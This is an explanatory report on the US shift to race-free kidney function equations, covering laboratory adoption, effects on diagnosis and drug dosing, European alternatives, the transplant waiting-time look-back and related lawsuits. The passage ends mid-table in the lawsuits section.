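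Several people within each institution could delay the change. Jonathan Genzen, who chaired the College's clinical chemistry committee, listed the steps in Bonislawski's *CAP Survey Sees Labs Aware of New Kidney Function Equations* (2022). A laboratory had to validate the formula and install it in both its own software and the hospital's records, and at many institutions a medical advisory board had to approve it. A large reference laboratory also had to give its customer laboratories time to prepare. Charles and colleagues add that smaller laboratories could be short of IT staff and money. The switch dates vary accordingly. CPL, a laboratory company, switched on December 13, 2021, whereas Marshfield Labs' *New Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI 2021) Equation* gives November 1, 2022, for every laboratory in its regional health system.

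Two commercial decisions probably mattered more than most of these. Labcorp switched on February 28, 2022, and its competitor Quest expected to finish changing its national network by the middle of that year, according to Quest Diagnostics' *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021) for Creatinine-based eGFR*. Both companies test blood for doctors' offices all over the country. If a central laboratory runs 20,000 creatinine tests a day and a small office laboratory runs ten, one software change at the central laboratory affects as many results as changes at 2,000 small ones, but a survey of laboratories counts it only once. When it announced the change, Labcorp (2022) said that American laboratories measure eGFR hundreds of millions of times a year, but it did not give its own share, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

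### How many laboratories switched

The College first measured adoption in March 2022, six months after the recommendation. It surveyed 6,317 laboratories, and 68 percent replied. Of those, 76.9 percent knew about the new equations and 30.3 percent had adopted them. Among laboratories that had not adopted them, about a third planned to switch by the end of the year and 58 percent did not know when they would, according to an article carried by The Hill.

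Genzen considered this fast compared with the adoption of earlier eGFR formulas. But the survey covered only about 11 percent of eligible US laboratories, and small ones, such as those in doctors' offices, were underrepresented and less likely to have switched. John Arthur, a kidney specialist who was not involved, suggested that laboratories that had already switched might also have been more willing to respond. Both problems would mean that fewer than 30 percent of laboratories had actually switched. The share of tests using the new equation could still have been higher than 30 percent, since Labcorp had just switched.

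If every laboratory with a planned date had kept to it, and no others had switched, adoption would have reached about 53 percent by the end of 2022. Adoption was 65.8 percent in the College's 2023 results, so some of the undecided laboratories had probably switched too.

Cystatin C, the marker that narrows the gap between Black and other patients, spread much more slowly. By 2023, only 7.3 percent of laboratories had adopted the formula that combines it with creatinine, up from under 3 percent a year earlier. More than half of the laboratories surveyed in 2022 cited limited options for running the test, about a quarter cited its cost, and about a quarter cited a lack of staff. Most laboratories had to send samples elsewhere, and Miller and colleagues note that this makes it hard to combine the cystatin C result with a creatinine result already on file.

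The newest figure covers only Michigan. The National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *A Vision for Laboratory Testing for Chronic Kidney Disease in Michigan* (2026) describes a survey sent to 103 hospital laboratories in January 2025. Of the 38 that answered the question about formulas, 33 (87 percent) had switched. Because the other 65 did not answer it, adoption among all 103 could be anywhere from 32 to 95 percent. For the country as a whole, the foundation still cited the 2023 result.

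The foundation wrote that many Michigan hospital laboratories, unlike the large national ones, had not yet adopted the new formula or its other recommendations on kidney testing. In April 2026, four and a half years after the task force's report, it was offering laboratories a ready-made email to announce the switch to doctors, with blanks for the laboratory's name and the starting date. A longer version, National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *Laboratory Communication Template*, also announces changes to urine testing.

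### Diagnoses on paper and care in practice

*Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* (Oliver, Nee and colleagues, 2024) examined how many people a full switch could reclassify in the US Military Health System. The study used blood results from 2016 to 2019 to calculate eGFR for 1.5 million adults by both the 2009 and the 2021 formula. It counted someone as having chronic kidney disease only if their eGFR stayed below 60 for at least 90 days.

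| Group | 2009 formula | 2021 formula | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black adults, eGFR below 60 | 4,147 | 6,556 | +58.1% |
| Non-Black adults, eGFR below 60 | 27,596 | 19,213 | −30.4% |
| Black adults, eGFR below 20 | 144 | 191 | +32.6% |
| Non-Black adults, eGFR below 20 | 719 | 515 | −28.4% |

The 58 percent rise looks dramatic partly because the disease was uncommon in this fairly young population. The share of Black adults with it went from 1.47 to 2.32 percent. Diao and colleagues' national projection, described in the previous section, implied a rise of only about 11 percent. Oliver and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the national projection's broader definition of the disease, which also counted people with too much of the protein albumin in their urine. These people have the disease whatever their eGFR, so fewer diagnoses depended on the formula.

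Among Black service members on active duty, the count rose from 216 to 523. A diagnosis can affect whether they are fit for duty and whether they stay in the forces, so an earlier warning could also harm their careers. The total number of patients fell by 18.8 percent, and Oliver and colleagues also warned against treating that as a reason to spend less on kidney care.

These recalculations of old blood tests show who would cross a threshold, but not whether a doctor then referred anyone or changed a prescription. The Stanford research on care after a switch addresses that question more directly, and it found no evidence of changed decisions on the outcomes it examined. The two findings are compatible, because a doctor may repeat a test that comes out just below 60, and a doctor who already distrusted the race term may have been ignoring it.

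Later work has also relied largely on recalculation. *When equations disagree* (2025) found that up to 29 percent of the patients studied no longer met the criteria for chronic kidney disease when the 2021 formula replaced the 2009 one. The study warns that this could delay diagnosis and referral, but it didn't follow patients to see whether delays occurred.

### Drug dosing

After laboratories removed race from their reports, doctors and pharmacists still lacked a common measure of kidney function. Many dosing rules go back to the 1976 Cockcroft-Gault formula, which never had a race term and so was not a target of the campaign. Pierre, Marzinke and colleagues explain in *AACC/NKF Guidance Document on Improving Equity in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that researchers used the formula to interpret drug studies and set dosing recommendations. A pharmacist following a label based on the formula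 has a reason to keep using it.

The formula estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × creatinine), × 0.85 if female

The 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 from the previous section has an eGFR of 19.2 under the 2021 formula. If he weighs 80 kilograms, Cockcroft-Gault gives him a clearance of 25.4. If a drug's dosing cut-off fell between those two numbers, his prescription would depend on which formula the pharmacist used.

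Body size accounts for some of the disagreement. Laboratories scale eGFR to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square meters, which makes patients comparable, but how fast a patient's kidneys clear a drug depends on their unscaled function. For people much larger or smaller than average, Miller and colleagues recommend undoing the scaling by multiplying eGFR by the patient's body surface area and dividing by 1.73. For a large person with a surface area of 2.2 square meters and an eGFR of 50, the value used for dosing would be about 64.

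Four years after laboratories were advised to adopt the 2021 equation, pharmacies had begun switching to it too, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Elaborations* (2025). The National Kidney Foundation is working with a coalition of US pharmacies to replace Cockcroft-Gault in prescribing, HMP Global Learning Network reported.

Newer drugs raise a different problem, because their cut-offs already use eGFR. A 2022 consensus on treating people with both type 2 diabetes and kidney disease recommends metformin at an eGFR of 30 or more and SGLT2 inhibitors, which protect the kidneys, at 20 or more. If the man in the example is Black and has diabetes, the old formula gave him an eGFR of 20.8, which made him eligible for an SGLT2 inhibitor but not for the transplant list. The new formula gives him 19.2, which makes him eligible for the transplant list but not for the drug. Oliver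 and colleagues worry that such shifts could widen an existing racial gap in the use of new drugs.

### Why Europe kept a different formula

European laboratories had less to remove. *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation* (2025) reports that administrative databases there often don't record race, and that laboratories commonly apply the 2009 formula to everyone without its race term. That formula is also more accurate than the American refit for people who are not Black, who are the great majority in Europe. *CYSTATIN C* (2024) reports that the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine therefore kept its support for the 2009 formula, without separate values for Black patients, and recommended more use of cystatin C.

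The practice amounts to deleting the race term, which left Black participants' estimates 7.1 points too low in the American test data.

The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) offers an alternative that adjusts to the population. It divides a patient's creatinine by a number called Q, the typical creatinine of healthy people of the same sex in that population. For someone over 40 whose creatinine is above Q, the formula is:

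eGFR = 107.3 × (creatinine ÷ Q)^−1.132 × 0.990^(age − 40)

A laboratory can estimate Q from local blood results without measuring anyone's GFR, so the formula is much easier to adapt than one that needs a new regression. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025) notes that the consortium recruited its Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo, whereas the Black participants used to develop the American formula were African Americans. Researchers have since validated the EKFC formula in the United States with American values of Q, according to *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* (2025).

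But someone still has to decide which population a patient belongs to. Suppose healthy men have a typical creatinine of 0.90 in one group and 1.02 in another. Giving each group its own Q raises the second group's eGFR by about 15 percent for the same creatinine result, almost the same increase as the 2009 race term produced. Using a single Q for a whole country avoids sorting patients by race, but the country's mix of people determines what creatinine level counts as normal.

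Data from Amsterdam show how much the starting formula matters. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation* (Huisman, Vosters and colleagues, 2026) used blood and urine samples that the HELIUS study collected from 21,617 adults in six ethnic groups between 2011 and 2015. The table shows how many had an eGFR below 60 under each formula.

| Formula | African Surinamese | Ghanaian | Other four groups |
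|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 with race term | 56 (1.3%) | 32 (1.4%) | 176 (1.2%) |
| 2009 without race term | 147 (3.5%) | 95 (4.1%) | 176 (1.2%) |
| 2021 | 97 (2.3%) | 67 (2.9%) | 125 (0.8%) |

In Europe, as in the United States, the American refit gives more low results among people of African descent than the 2009 formula as published. But it gives fewer low results in every group than the version European laboratories commonly use. Switching to it could therefore delay diagnosis for Black Europeans, even though it led to earlier diagnosis for Black Americans.

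Huisman and colleagues emphasize that the 2009 and 2021 formulas agreed on whether a person had chronic kidney disease in about 99 percent of cases. Their conclusion that doctors can use the formulas interchangeably is too strong, because the participants were 44 years old on average, few were near the cut-off, and most of those with the disease qualified because of albumin in their urine, which no eGFR formula affects. Agreement across all participants can be high even when twice as many Ghanaian participants fall below 60.

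The diagnosis counts are also inconsistent. The paper lists 1,565 people in the other four groups with enough albumin in their urine to be diagnosed on that basis alone, but only 1,526 with the disease under the 2021 formula. This does not affect the eGFR counts in the table. But nobody measured the participants' GFR directly, so the study cannot show which formula was closest to their true kidney function.

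## Giving waiting time back to Black kidney transplant candidates

When a laboratory switched equations, a Black patient's next eGFR came out lower, but the patient did not get back the months or years already spent just short of the transplant threshold. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for distributing donated organs in the United States, and a nonprofit called UNOS has long run it under federal contract. The network could restore the lost time because it controls both the rule for counting waiting time and the computer record of each candidate's start date.

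### What starts the clock

A candidate with an earlier start date generally gets a kidney sooner than an otherwise similar candidate with a later one. In Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, the transplant researcher Jesse Schold explains that priority depends partly on biological factors but largely on time spent waiting. The rule for adults, which Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, reprints, sets the start date at the earliest of these:

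- the day the candidate registers, if kidney function is already 20 or less
- the day after registration when it falls to 20 or less
- the day the candidate began regular dialysis

A hospital may register an adult at any time, but registration alone does not start their waiting time. For example, an adult with an eGFR of 22 who is not on dialysis gains no time.

Under the rule, time on dialysis counts toward a patient's waiting time from the first day, even if he registers years later, but time with a low eGFR counts only from registration. If a patient's eGFR falls to 19 in 2018 and nobody refers him for a transplant until 2020, he gets no credit for those two years unless he was on dialysis.

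The race term could therefore delay a Black patient in two ways. A registered candidate could stay on the list with an eGFR of 21 or 22 without gaining waiting time. An unregistered patient could miss a referral because the doctor saw an eGFR of 22 instead of 19, and then start gaining waiting time only when dialysis began.

### The ban and the look-back

The network's board voted on June 27, 2022, to ban race terms from any eGFR used for its purposes. Healio (2022) reported that the board had approved a quick 30-day rollout, so the ban began on July 27. It essentially applied only from then on. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* slightly overstates this when it says the ban did not apply to Black people already on the list. According to Transplant Living, a website for patients, hospitals could correct these candidates' start dates, but only as far back as the day of registration,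 so candidates could not recover time lost before they joined the list.

The board unanimously approved the look-back as a separate rule in December 2022, and it took effect on January 5, 2023, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. A press release about the main study of the policy, Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, wrongly places the announcement in December 2023, as does the American Kidney Fund. By then hospitals were almost a year into the work, so anyone comparing transplant rates before and after that date would count most of the look-back's early effects as happening before the policy.

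The committees that designed the look-back first proposed making it voluntary because they expected hospitals with long waiting lists to oppose a requirement, according to Poff's briefing for the board, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (2022). But the most frequent request in public comments was to make it mandatory. In the comments published with OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022), the transplant center at UC San Diego argued that under a voluntary rule some candidates would lose out because their hospital could not or would not provide the staff. The committees then made the look-back mandatory.

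They also considered giving every affected candidate the same amount of time, which would have been far less work. They rejected the idea because the delay varied so much between candidates.

Researchers had suggested a different remedy a year earlier, as Healio (2021) reported. They calculated that Black patients would need to qualify at an eGFR of 24 or 25, and White patients at 20, for both groups to spend equal time in the advanced stages of kidney disease. This would not have required old records, but it would have made the threshold depend on race while others were removing race from the eGFR formula.

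### From an old blood test to a new start date

OPTN's *For professionals*, a set of answers for transplant staff, lays out what each hospital had to do:

1. Before reviewing its list, the hospital told all its kidney candidates, whatever their race, about the policy. Candidates could then supply old results of their own or report that the network had their race wrong.
2. Staff picked out the candidates registered as Black or African American, including those registered with more than one race. The network supplied a list of names but could not tell which of them had lost time, because it had never collected data on which eGFR formula hospitals used.
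3. Staff looked for old blood results in the hospital's own records and asked the candidates and their kidney doctors for more. For a candidate on dialysis, they needed a result from before dialysis began.
4. They checked whether the eGFR was above 20 with the race term and 20 or less without it. Many old laboratory reports showed both values. If a report showed only the higher one, staff could recalculate it with any race-free formula.
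5. A physician or surgeon signed an application, and the hospital sent it to the network by fax or secure email with the evidence. If the application was complete, the network moved the start date back to the date of the old test.
6. The hospital told all its candidates whether they were eligible. By January 3, 2024, it also had to send the network a signed statement, called an attestation, that it had notified everyone and applied for every eligible candidate.

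Suppose a Black man began dialysis in December 2019 and registered for a transplant in June 2020. His waiting time was counted from the start of dialysis. In 2023 his hospital finds a laboratory report from March 2018 that gives his eGFR as 22 with the adjustment for Black patients and 19 without it. The network changes his start date to March 2018, which adds 21 months to his waiting time. If candidates like him usually wait five years in his area, he reaches five years in March 2023 instead of December 2024.

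A candidate whose only old result was 14 with the race term and 11 without it would get no waiting time back, because he qualified either way. The network's kidney committee added this test to separate delays caused by the race term from late referral, which can happen to patients of any race.

The test separates them only roughly. It checks whether the race term mattered on the day of the old blood test, but the credit runs from that day to the candidate's existing start date. Suppose the man's eGFR, even with the race term, had fallen to 20 by September 2018. After that, the race term no longer kept him from qualifying, so something else must have kept him off the list. He still gets credit for the 15 months from September 2018 to December 2019. The calculation also assumes he would have registered on the day of the March test, since an eGFR ordinarily earns no waiting time before registration.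 The briefing's description of the remedy as "the exact amount of waiting time they would have received" is therefore too strong.

For other patients the same requirement is too strict. With the 2009 formula, the race term changed whether someone qualified for waiting time only while the eGFR without it was between about 17.3 and 20. A patient whose eGFR without the race term was 21 on one blood test and 16 on the next passed through that range and may well have lost time, but he gets none back because neither result falls within it.

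Whether a candidate qualifies can also depend on the formula. The network told staff that they could make the old MDRD formula race-neutral by answering "non-Black" in an online calculator. That deletes the race term, which gives lower results than the 2021 refit. For example, a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.3 has an eGFR of about 22 under the 2009 formula. Deleting its race term lowers his result to about 19, which qualifies him, but the 2021 refit gives 20.6, which does not. The committees considered requiring the 2021 formula but decided against it because the ban had left the choice of formula open and they wanted to treat past and future candidates alike.

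They argued longest about people already on dialysis. Some members wanted to exclude them because many had reached the list late for other reasons, and because blood results from before dialysis would be hard to find. The majority included them, reasoning that an inflated eGFR could have caused the late referral. The decision affected most of the people the policy was meant for. In the two years before the ban, 63 percent of newly listed Black candidates qualified for waiting time through dialysis, according to Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*.

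### How much time candidates gained

Hospitals started slowly. *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) shows that the network processed 98 changes in January 2023, 47 in February, and 2,320 in June, the busiest month. By July 5, the network had completed 6,103 changes, but only 12 of 232 kidney programs had sent in their attestations, because a program could attest only once it had finished. All 230 programs then active had attested by January 4, 2024.

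The totals for the third period below come from a March 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, as reported by HealthDay (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

| Period starting January 2023 | Time restored | Median gain | Transplants among those credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| To July 5, 2023 | 6,103 changes | 1.7 years | 506 |
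| To January 3, 2024 | 14,701 changes, for 13,528 patients | 1.7 years | 2,867 |
| To June 2025 | 21,119 candidates | 1.7 years | 7,484 |

In the first year, a quarter of the changed registrations gained 0.9 years or less, a quarter gained 2.9 years or more, and the largest gain was 21 years. By June 2025, candidates had gained a total of 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years each. The average is well above the median because a small number of people gained many years. Even the median gain is substantial, since waits for a kidney average three to five years.

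Schold found that 32 percent of all Black candidates' listings received a waiting-time change in the year after the policy began. These listings include those of people whom the race term never delayed, and nobody knows how many candidates were eligible, so the share of eligible candidates who got time back is unknown. The committees had considered making each hospital report which candidates were eligible, but collecting new data would have required another round of public comment. To avoid the delay, they settled for the attestation.

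Khazanchi told the Inquirer he was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received a change. The published figures are not quite consistent, since 21,119 would be about 37 percent of the Black candidates in the study. The discrepancy may come from how people and listings were counted. Howell's first-year counts show that 57 percent of the changed registrations belonged to men, although Glasgow describes most of those who gained time as female. Women were only slightly overrepresented, at 42.5 percent of changed registrations versus about 40 percent of all Black registrations.

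### Whether more Black patients got transplants

Khazanchi and colleagues used an interrupted time series, a method for judging a policy that begins everywhere on one date. Researchers calculate the outcome for each month, fit one line to the months before the policy and another to the months after it, and look for a break between them. In its simplest form the model is:

rate = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the start

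Here "after" is 0 before the policy and 1 from its start. The coefficient *b* is the trend before the policy, *c* is the sudden change in level when the policy begins, and *d* is any change in the trend afterward. The model includes *b* because a simple comparison of averages would count improvements that were already under way as effects of the policy.

The study covered 181,314 candidates from January 2022 to June 2025. For Black candidates, transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began and then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. At that pace, the decline would take more than four years to cancel the initial increase. For everyone else, the initial increase was 0.6 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant, and the rate then fell at the same pace. Black candidates therefore kept their gain relative to others during the study. White candidates still had the highest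 transplant rate.

An interrupted time series can show when a break happened, but it can't rule out other causes at the same time. The comparison with other candidates helps here, because a general rise in donated kidneys should have raised both groups' rates. The timing of the break is less convincing. The network had processed only 145 changes by the end of February 2023, so the policy should have raised transplants gradually over the year, not in one step in January. The baseline was also only twelve months long, and the ban on race terms began midway through it. The step of 5.3 is best read as a rough summary of how much higher the rate was after the policy began.

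*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, also supports the main finding. The study followed 166,099 adult candidates for 14 months before and after the policy began, adjusting for sex, age, dialysis time, insurance, diagnosis and other characteristics. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose significantly for Black candidates, but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list fell in both groups, with no apparent difference between them, so there is no evidence yet that the look-back reduced deaths among people still waiting.

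Li made a simpler before-and-after comparison between people listed in the year before the ban and people listed in the year after it. The chance that a Black candidate would receive a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.7 to 26.9 percent, a gain of 3.2 points. For Asian candidates, to whom the race term never applied, it rose from 18.0 to 21.3 percent, a gain of 3.3 points. White and Hispanic candidates gained only about one point each. Some of the improvement for Black candidates may therefore have come from causes unrelated to either rule.

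The ban's effect is easier to see in how Black candidates qualified. The share who got their start date from dialysis fell from 63 percent in the two years before the ban to 52 percent in the two years after it. The share who had a qualifying blood result when they registered rose from 35 to 46 percent. Among Black transplant recipients, the share who received a kidney before needing dialysis rose from 11.5 to 15 percent. The look-back overlapped with most of this period, so Li could not separate the effects of the two rules.

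### Who the look-back missed

The policy depended on old blood results, and many candidates had none that their hospital could find. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant center in Illinois, assigned staff to the search for a full year. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, describe what happened to the 274 Black patients on the center's list from UNOS:

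| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory result available | 104 |
| No longer on the waiting list | 26 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 274 candidates whom Obayemi and colleagues call eligible were simply the Black candidates UNOS had identified. Some of the 104 without a qualifying result may never have lost any time. Others probably had the right blood test at a clinic, an emergency room or a commercial laboratory whose records Northwestern could not see. The study's data don't distinguish these two groups.

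Two other centers reported that 26 and 54.3 percent of their candidates gained time. Differences in patients and in effort could each explain part of that range. Some hospitals contacted kidney doctors and encouraged patients to check their own papers, while others looked mainly at the records they already had. At a July 2024 committee meeting, some participants said dialysis units had given their programs little help in finding documents (OPTN, 2024).

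Old results can also be lost. Obayemi and colleagues cite reports of clinics and health systems that erased eGFRs calculated with the race term. A report showing both the race-adjusted and race-free values is the simplest evidence a patient can offer, though erasing the old values may have seemed a sensible part of the switch to a race-free formula. A laboratory that deletes the old eGFR should at least keep the creatinine result and its date, but these might not be enough, because the rule requires a laboratory report with the race-adjusted value.

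The need for old records may favor patients who had better access to care. Schold points out that they probably had more blood tests and could get the results more easily. At Northwestern, patients who gained time did not differ significantly from the others in insurance, education or neighborhood deprivation. But the study was small, and everyone in it had already gotten onto a transplant list.

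Patients who received the least medical care may have no earlier test results. Some people learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail and they need emergency dialysis, which doctors call "crashing onto dialysis." Khazanchi suggested this as one possible reason why so few Black candidates had their waiting time changed. The race term did not delay a diagnosis for someone who never had a blood test, so the policy gives that person no waiting time back, even though they may have been treated worse than a patient with a long medical record.

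The look-back also did nothing for people who never joined the list. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that Black patients had 20 percent lower odds than White patients of reaching the waiting list and 54 percent lower odds of getting a transplant before dialysis. Even among Americans with kidney failure who are referred for a transplant, nearly half never begin the process of being considered for one, according to NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026). Garimella, a kidney specialist interviewed by ConsultantLive, thought the policy had helped people already on the list but that getting onto it remained the challenge, and not only for Black patients.

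The remedy also came too late for candidates who had already died or received a kidney. Calvin Henry, who commented on the original proposal, wrote that more than 1,400 Black kidney candidates died each year while waiting. He urged the network to have hospitals begin their reviews within 30 days. The final rule set only a deadline for finishing the reviews, and Northwestern's table shows that some candidates died or left the list before the center could assess them. Some patients sued over the time they had lost.

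### Competition for scarce kidneys

In a leaflet for patients, OPTN (2024) promised that a candidate's waiting time would "either stay the same or increase." This made the policy easier to accept, since no hospital had to tell anyone that they had lost time. But when one candidate gains 21 months, everyone whose start date falls between that candidate's old and new dates moves back one place, even though their own dates have not changed.

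In 2022, a member of the network's transplant coordinators committee objected that using a result from two years before dialysis could put other patients at a disadvantage. After the results came in, supporters replied that no such harm had appeared. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who was not involved in Khazanchi's study, concluded in a commentary quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that better transplant care for Black patients did not seem to have hurt anyone else. Garimella also argued that correcting the injustice had not taken anything from others.

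The study gives this reply some support. Black patients made up 31 percent of the candidates, so if their gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings had come entirely from other candidates, the rate for those candidates would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. Instead it rose by 0.6, a change small enough to be due to chance. HCPLive (2026) also reports no significant change in transplants from living donors for either group.

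But reordering the waiting list does not add kidneys, so if both groups' transplant rates rose or held steady, the extra kidneys came from somewhere else. According to the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025), American hospitals performed a record 28,142 kidney transplants in 2023, largely because of more transplants from deceased donors. Patients of other races could therefore receive as many kidneys as before and still receive fewer than they would have if the list had not been reordered.

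In Li's counts, kidney transplants rose from 49,296 in the two years before the ban to 54,621 in the two years after it, while the share going to Black recipients rose from 28.4 to 30.2 percent. If that share had stayed the same, Black patients would have received about 980 fewer kidneys and everyone else about 980 more. The look-back can't account for all of this shift, because the mix of people joining the list was also changing. Patients of other races still received about 2,800 more transplants than in the earlier period. We can fairly conclude that growth in supply softened the policy's effect on them, but they may still have received fewer transplants than they would have without the policy.

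Some of the people who moved back were Black. About two-thirds of Black candidates' listings did not change, and those candidates fell behind others with better records. At the coordinators committee's meeting, one member said about 80 percent of the candidates at her program were Black. In such a queue, the look-back mostly reorders Black patients among themselves, partly according to whose old blood tests someone could find.

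Another objection is that the remedy is limited to Black candidates. Two patients might both have had an unadjusted eGFR of 19 in March 2018, begun dialysis in December 2019 and registered the next year. If one is Black and his doctor saw an adjusted value of 22, his waiting time now starts in March 2018. If the other is White and his doctor saw 19 but never referred him, his starts in December 2019. Some committee members thought it unfair to compensate only one of them, because late referral harms patients of every race.

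The network answers that only one of them had a race term in his eGFR. The White patient's doctor could see from the report that he qualified for the list, but the race term hid this from the Black patient's doctor. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, and the rule respects it by excluding Black candidates whose doctors never used the race term. It is a weaker reason for the size of the credit, because the Black patient also gets back time when his adjusted eGFR was already below 20 and his doctor, like the White patient's, failed to refer him. A more exact rule would have stopped the credit on the day he qualified under the old formula, but that would have required a second well-timed blood result for each candidate, and many hospitals could not find even one.

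The objection about scarcity also depends on what people think the order should have been. If the race term wrongly held Black patients back, the look-back took away an advantage that other candidates should not have had. Those who think the term made estimates more accurate, as Williams does, will see the restored time as a preference. The main test data described earlier included too few Black patients near the transplant threshold to settle this.

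### What hospitals must still do

The first review was due by January 3, 2024, but the policy is still in force. Hospitals must check newly registered candidates and apply to restore waiting time for everyone who qualifies, because someone who joins the list today may have an old blood result that the race term kept above 20.

After the deadline, the network's compliance committee asked for clearer instructions, even though every program had attested that it had finished the first review. The board approved stricter duties in June 2025, and they took effect on September 10, 2025, according to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025). The committee in charge had proposed that hospitals have written procedures for confirming each candidate's race, sending notices and searching for old results, including a list of the sources they check, according to Poff's *Monitor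 Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025). Hospitals would also have to tell a candidate the outcome of an application within ten business days of hearing from the network.

The proposal also made clear that hospitals had to assess inactive candidates and candidates waiting for more than one organ. The earlier instructions had covered candidates waiting for more than one organ only if they were also registered for a kidney alone.

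The most disputed part of the sponsoring committee's proposal was a requirement that hospitals tell everyone registered since January 4, 2024, whether they were eligible and what had happened to any application. Most of the network's other committees that commented objected that this would take staff away from other work, and some people thought it unfair to impose new duties retroactively. Only the patients' committee raised no such concern. The sponsoring committee kept the requirement, arguing that candidates should get the same information no matter when they registered, and proposed giving hospitals a year to comply.

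The policy was still in place in June 2026, according to Schold. Khazanchi advises Black patients who joined the list more recently to ask whether they qualify.

### Race in the scoring of donated kidneys

The network also used race to judge donated kidneys. Its Kidney Donor Profile Index scores each deceased donor's kidney from 0 to 100 percent, with lower scores for kidneys that should last longer. The score affects which candidates are offered the kidney first and how willing a hospital is to accept it. Until October 2024, the formula gave a kidney from a Black donor a worse score than an otherwise identical one from a donor of another race. The National Kidney Foundation's *A Kidney Transplant Equity Milestone* (2024) reports that the network announced on June 28, 2024, that it would end this practice, after a campaign by the foundation and more than 2,000 patient advocates. The network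 also stopped counting hepatitis C against a kidney.

This correction applied only going forward. A kidney stays usable for only a short time outside the body, so nobody could go back and offer the ones that hospitals had turned down because of the old scores. The network also had no running total to adjust, like a candidate's waiting time. A patient who might have received one of those kidneys usually has no way of knowing it.

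*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the year before the change with the year after it. The number of kidneys from Black donors that scored in the best range, 0 to 20 percent, rose by 144 percent. Hospitals used 71.5 percent of kidneys from Black donors, up from 66.9 percent, and 72.1 percent of kidneys from other donors, up from 70.1 percent. The increase was 2.6 points larger for kidneys from Black donors.

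Within most score ranges, however, hospitals used a smaller share of Black donors' kidneys than before. This could reflect growing reluctance, but moving kidneys between ranges can also lower these shares, even if hospitals treat every kidney as they did before. For example, hospitals might use 90 percent of the kidneys in the best range and 75 percent in the next one. If the new formula moves a group of kidneys that hospitals use 80 percent of the time up into the best range, that range's average falls because 80 is below 90. The next range's average also falls, because hospitals used the kidneys it lost more often than the others in that range.

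He and colleagues conclude that the overall gain came mainly from kidneys moving into ranges that the network offers to candidates in a different order. They also found that hospitals and organ agencies bypassed the official order less often, in 16.8 percent of cases, down from 20.2 percent the year before. Other regulatory changes in the same period may explain part of these improvements.

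## Lawsuits and federal rules on race terms in medical tools

Restored waiting time helps only patients who can still receive a kidney from the list. Dexter Welch, a Black patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, began dialysis on April 24, 2018, and his waiting time ran from that day. In late 2023 the hospital found a September 2011 blood test that put his eGFR at 23 with the race term and 19 without it. Under the look-back, UNOS added the 2,417 days between that test and his first dialysis, about 6.6 years. But Vanderbilt had marked him inactive in October 2022 because he was so ill, and inactive candidates cannot receive a kidney. These facts come from the February 2025 ruling in his lawsuit, which FindLaw published as *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*.

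Anthony Randall and Cleveland Holt no longer needed to be on the kidney transplant waiting list because both had received kidneys. Randall, a patient at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, got his soon after he sued in April 2023. AJC, an Atlanta newspaper, reported that Holt, a veteran in Georgia, learned he should have been on the list in 2016 instead of 2019. His daughter gave him one of her kidneys, according to WSB Radio.

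All three men want money for the harm the delay did to them, and a finding that it was racial discrimination. The harms alleged in *Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2024) include worse kidney disease, dialysis, medical bills and lost wages. Randall also says that Cedars-Sinai called him in for a transplant in December 2022, and that he waited 17 hours without food or drink before the kidney went to someone else. He argues that with the right waiting time it would have been his.

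Patients' main federal claim rests on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination in programs that receive federal financial assistance. A patient who sues under it has to prove that the discrimination was intentional.

### Where the suits stand

Most rulings so far are on motions to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes that the patient's account is true and decides only whether it would amount to a violation of the law. On a later motion for summary judgment, the judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find for the side opposing the motion, based on the evidence. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) covers the Georgia case.

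| Suit | Federal court | Main ruling | Result |
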